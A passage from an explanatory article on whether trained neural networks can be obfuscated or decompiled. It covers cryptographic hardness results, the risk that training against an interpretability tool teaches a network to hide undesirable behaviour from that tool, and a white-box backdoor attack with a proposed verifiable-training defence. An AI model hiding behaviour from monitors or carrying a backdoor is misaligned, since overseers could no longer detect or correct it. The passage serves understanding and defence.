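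A network can also be unreadable without any cryptography. ARC still can't explain most of the neurons in its 432-weight network, which nobody obfuscated. Kaneko's argument concerns rules that someone can relearn from examples, but relearning a rule produces another network, which may be just as hard to read. So even if training never produces obfuscation in the cryptographers' sense, decompiling trained networks may still be impractical.

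Training might hide things more actively if developers penalized a network whenever an interpretability tool found something undesirable inside it. Gradient descent would favour any change that stopped the tool from finding it, even if the undesirable behaviour remained. The theorems don't cover this case. The behaviour would need to be hidden from only one tool, which is much easier than hiding it from every efficient algorithm.

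For now, the worst-case results matter most to people who receive a network from someone they don't trust. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues suggest that a customer could require proof that the developer ran the agreed training procedure, with random numbers that the developer didn't choose. This would rule out their white-box attack, but producing such a proof takes considerably more computation than the training. The customer would also need to know which procedure to ask for, and many customers hire a developer because they lack that expertise.
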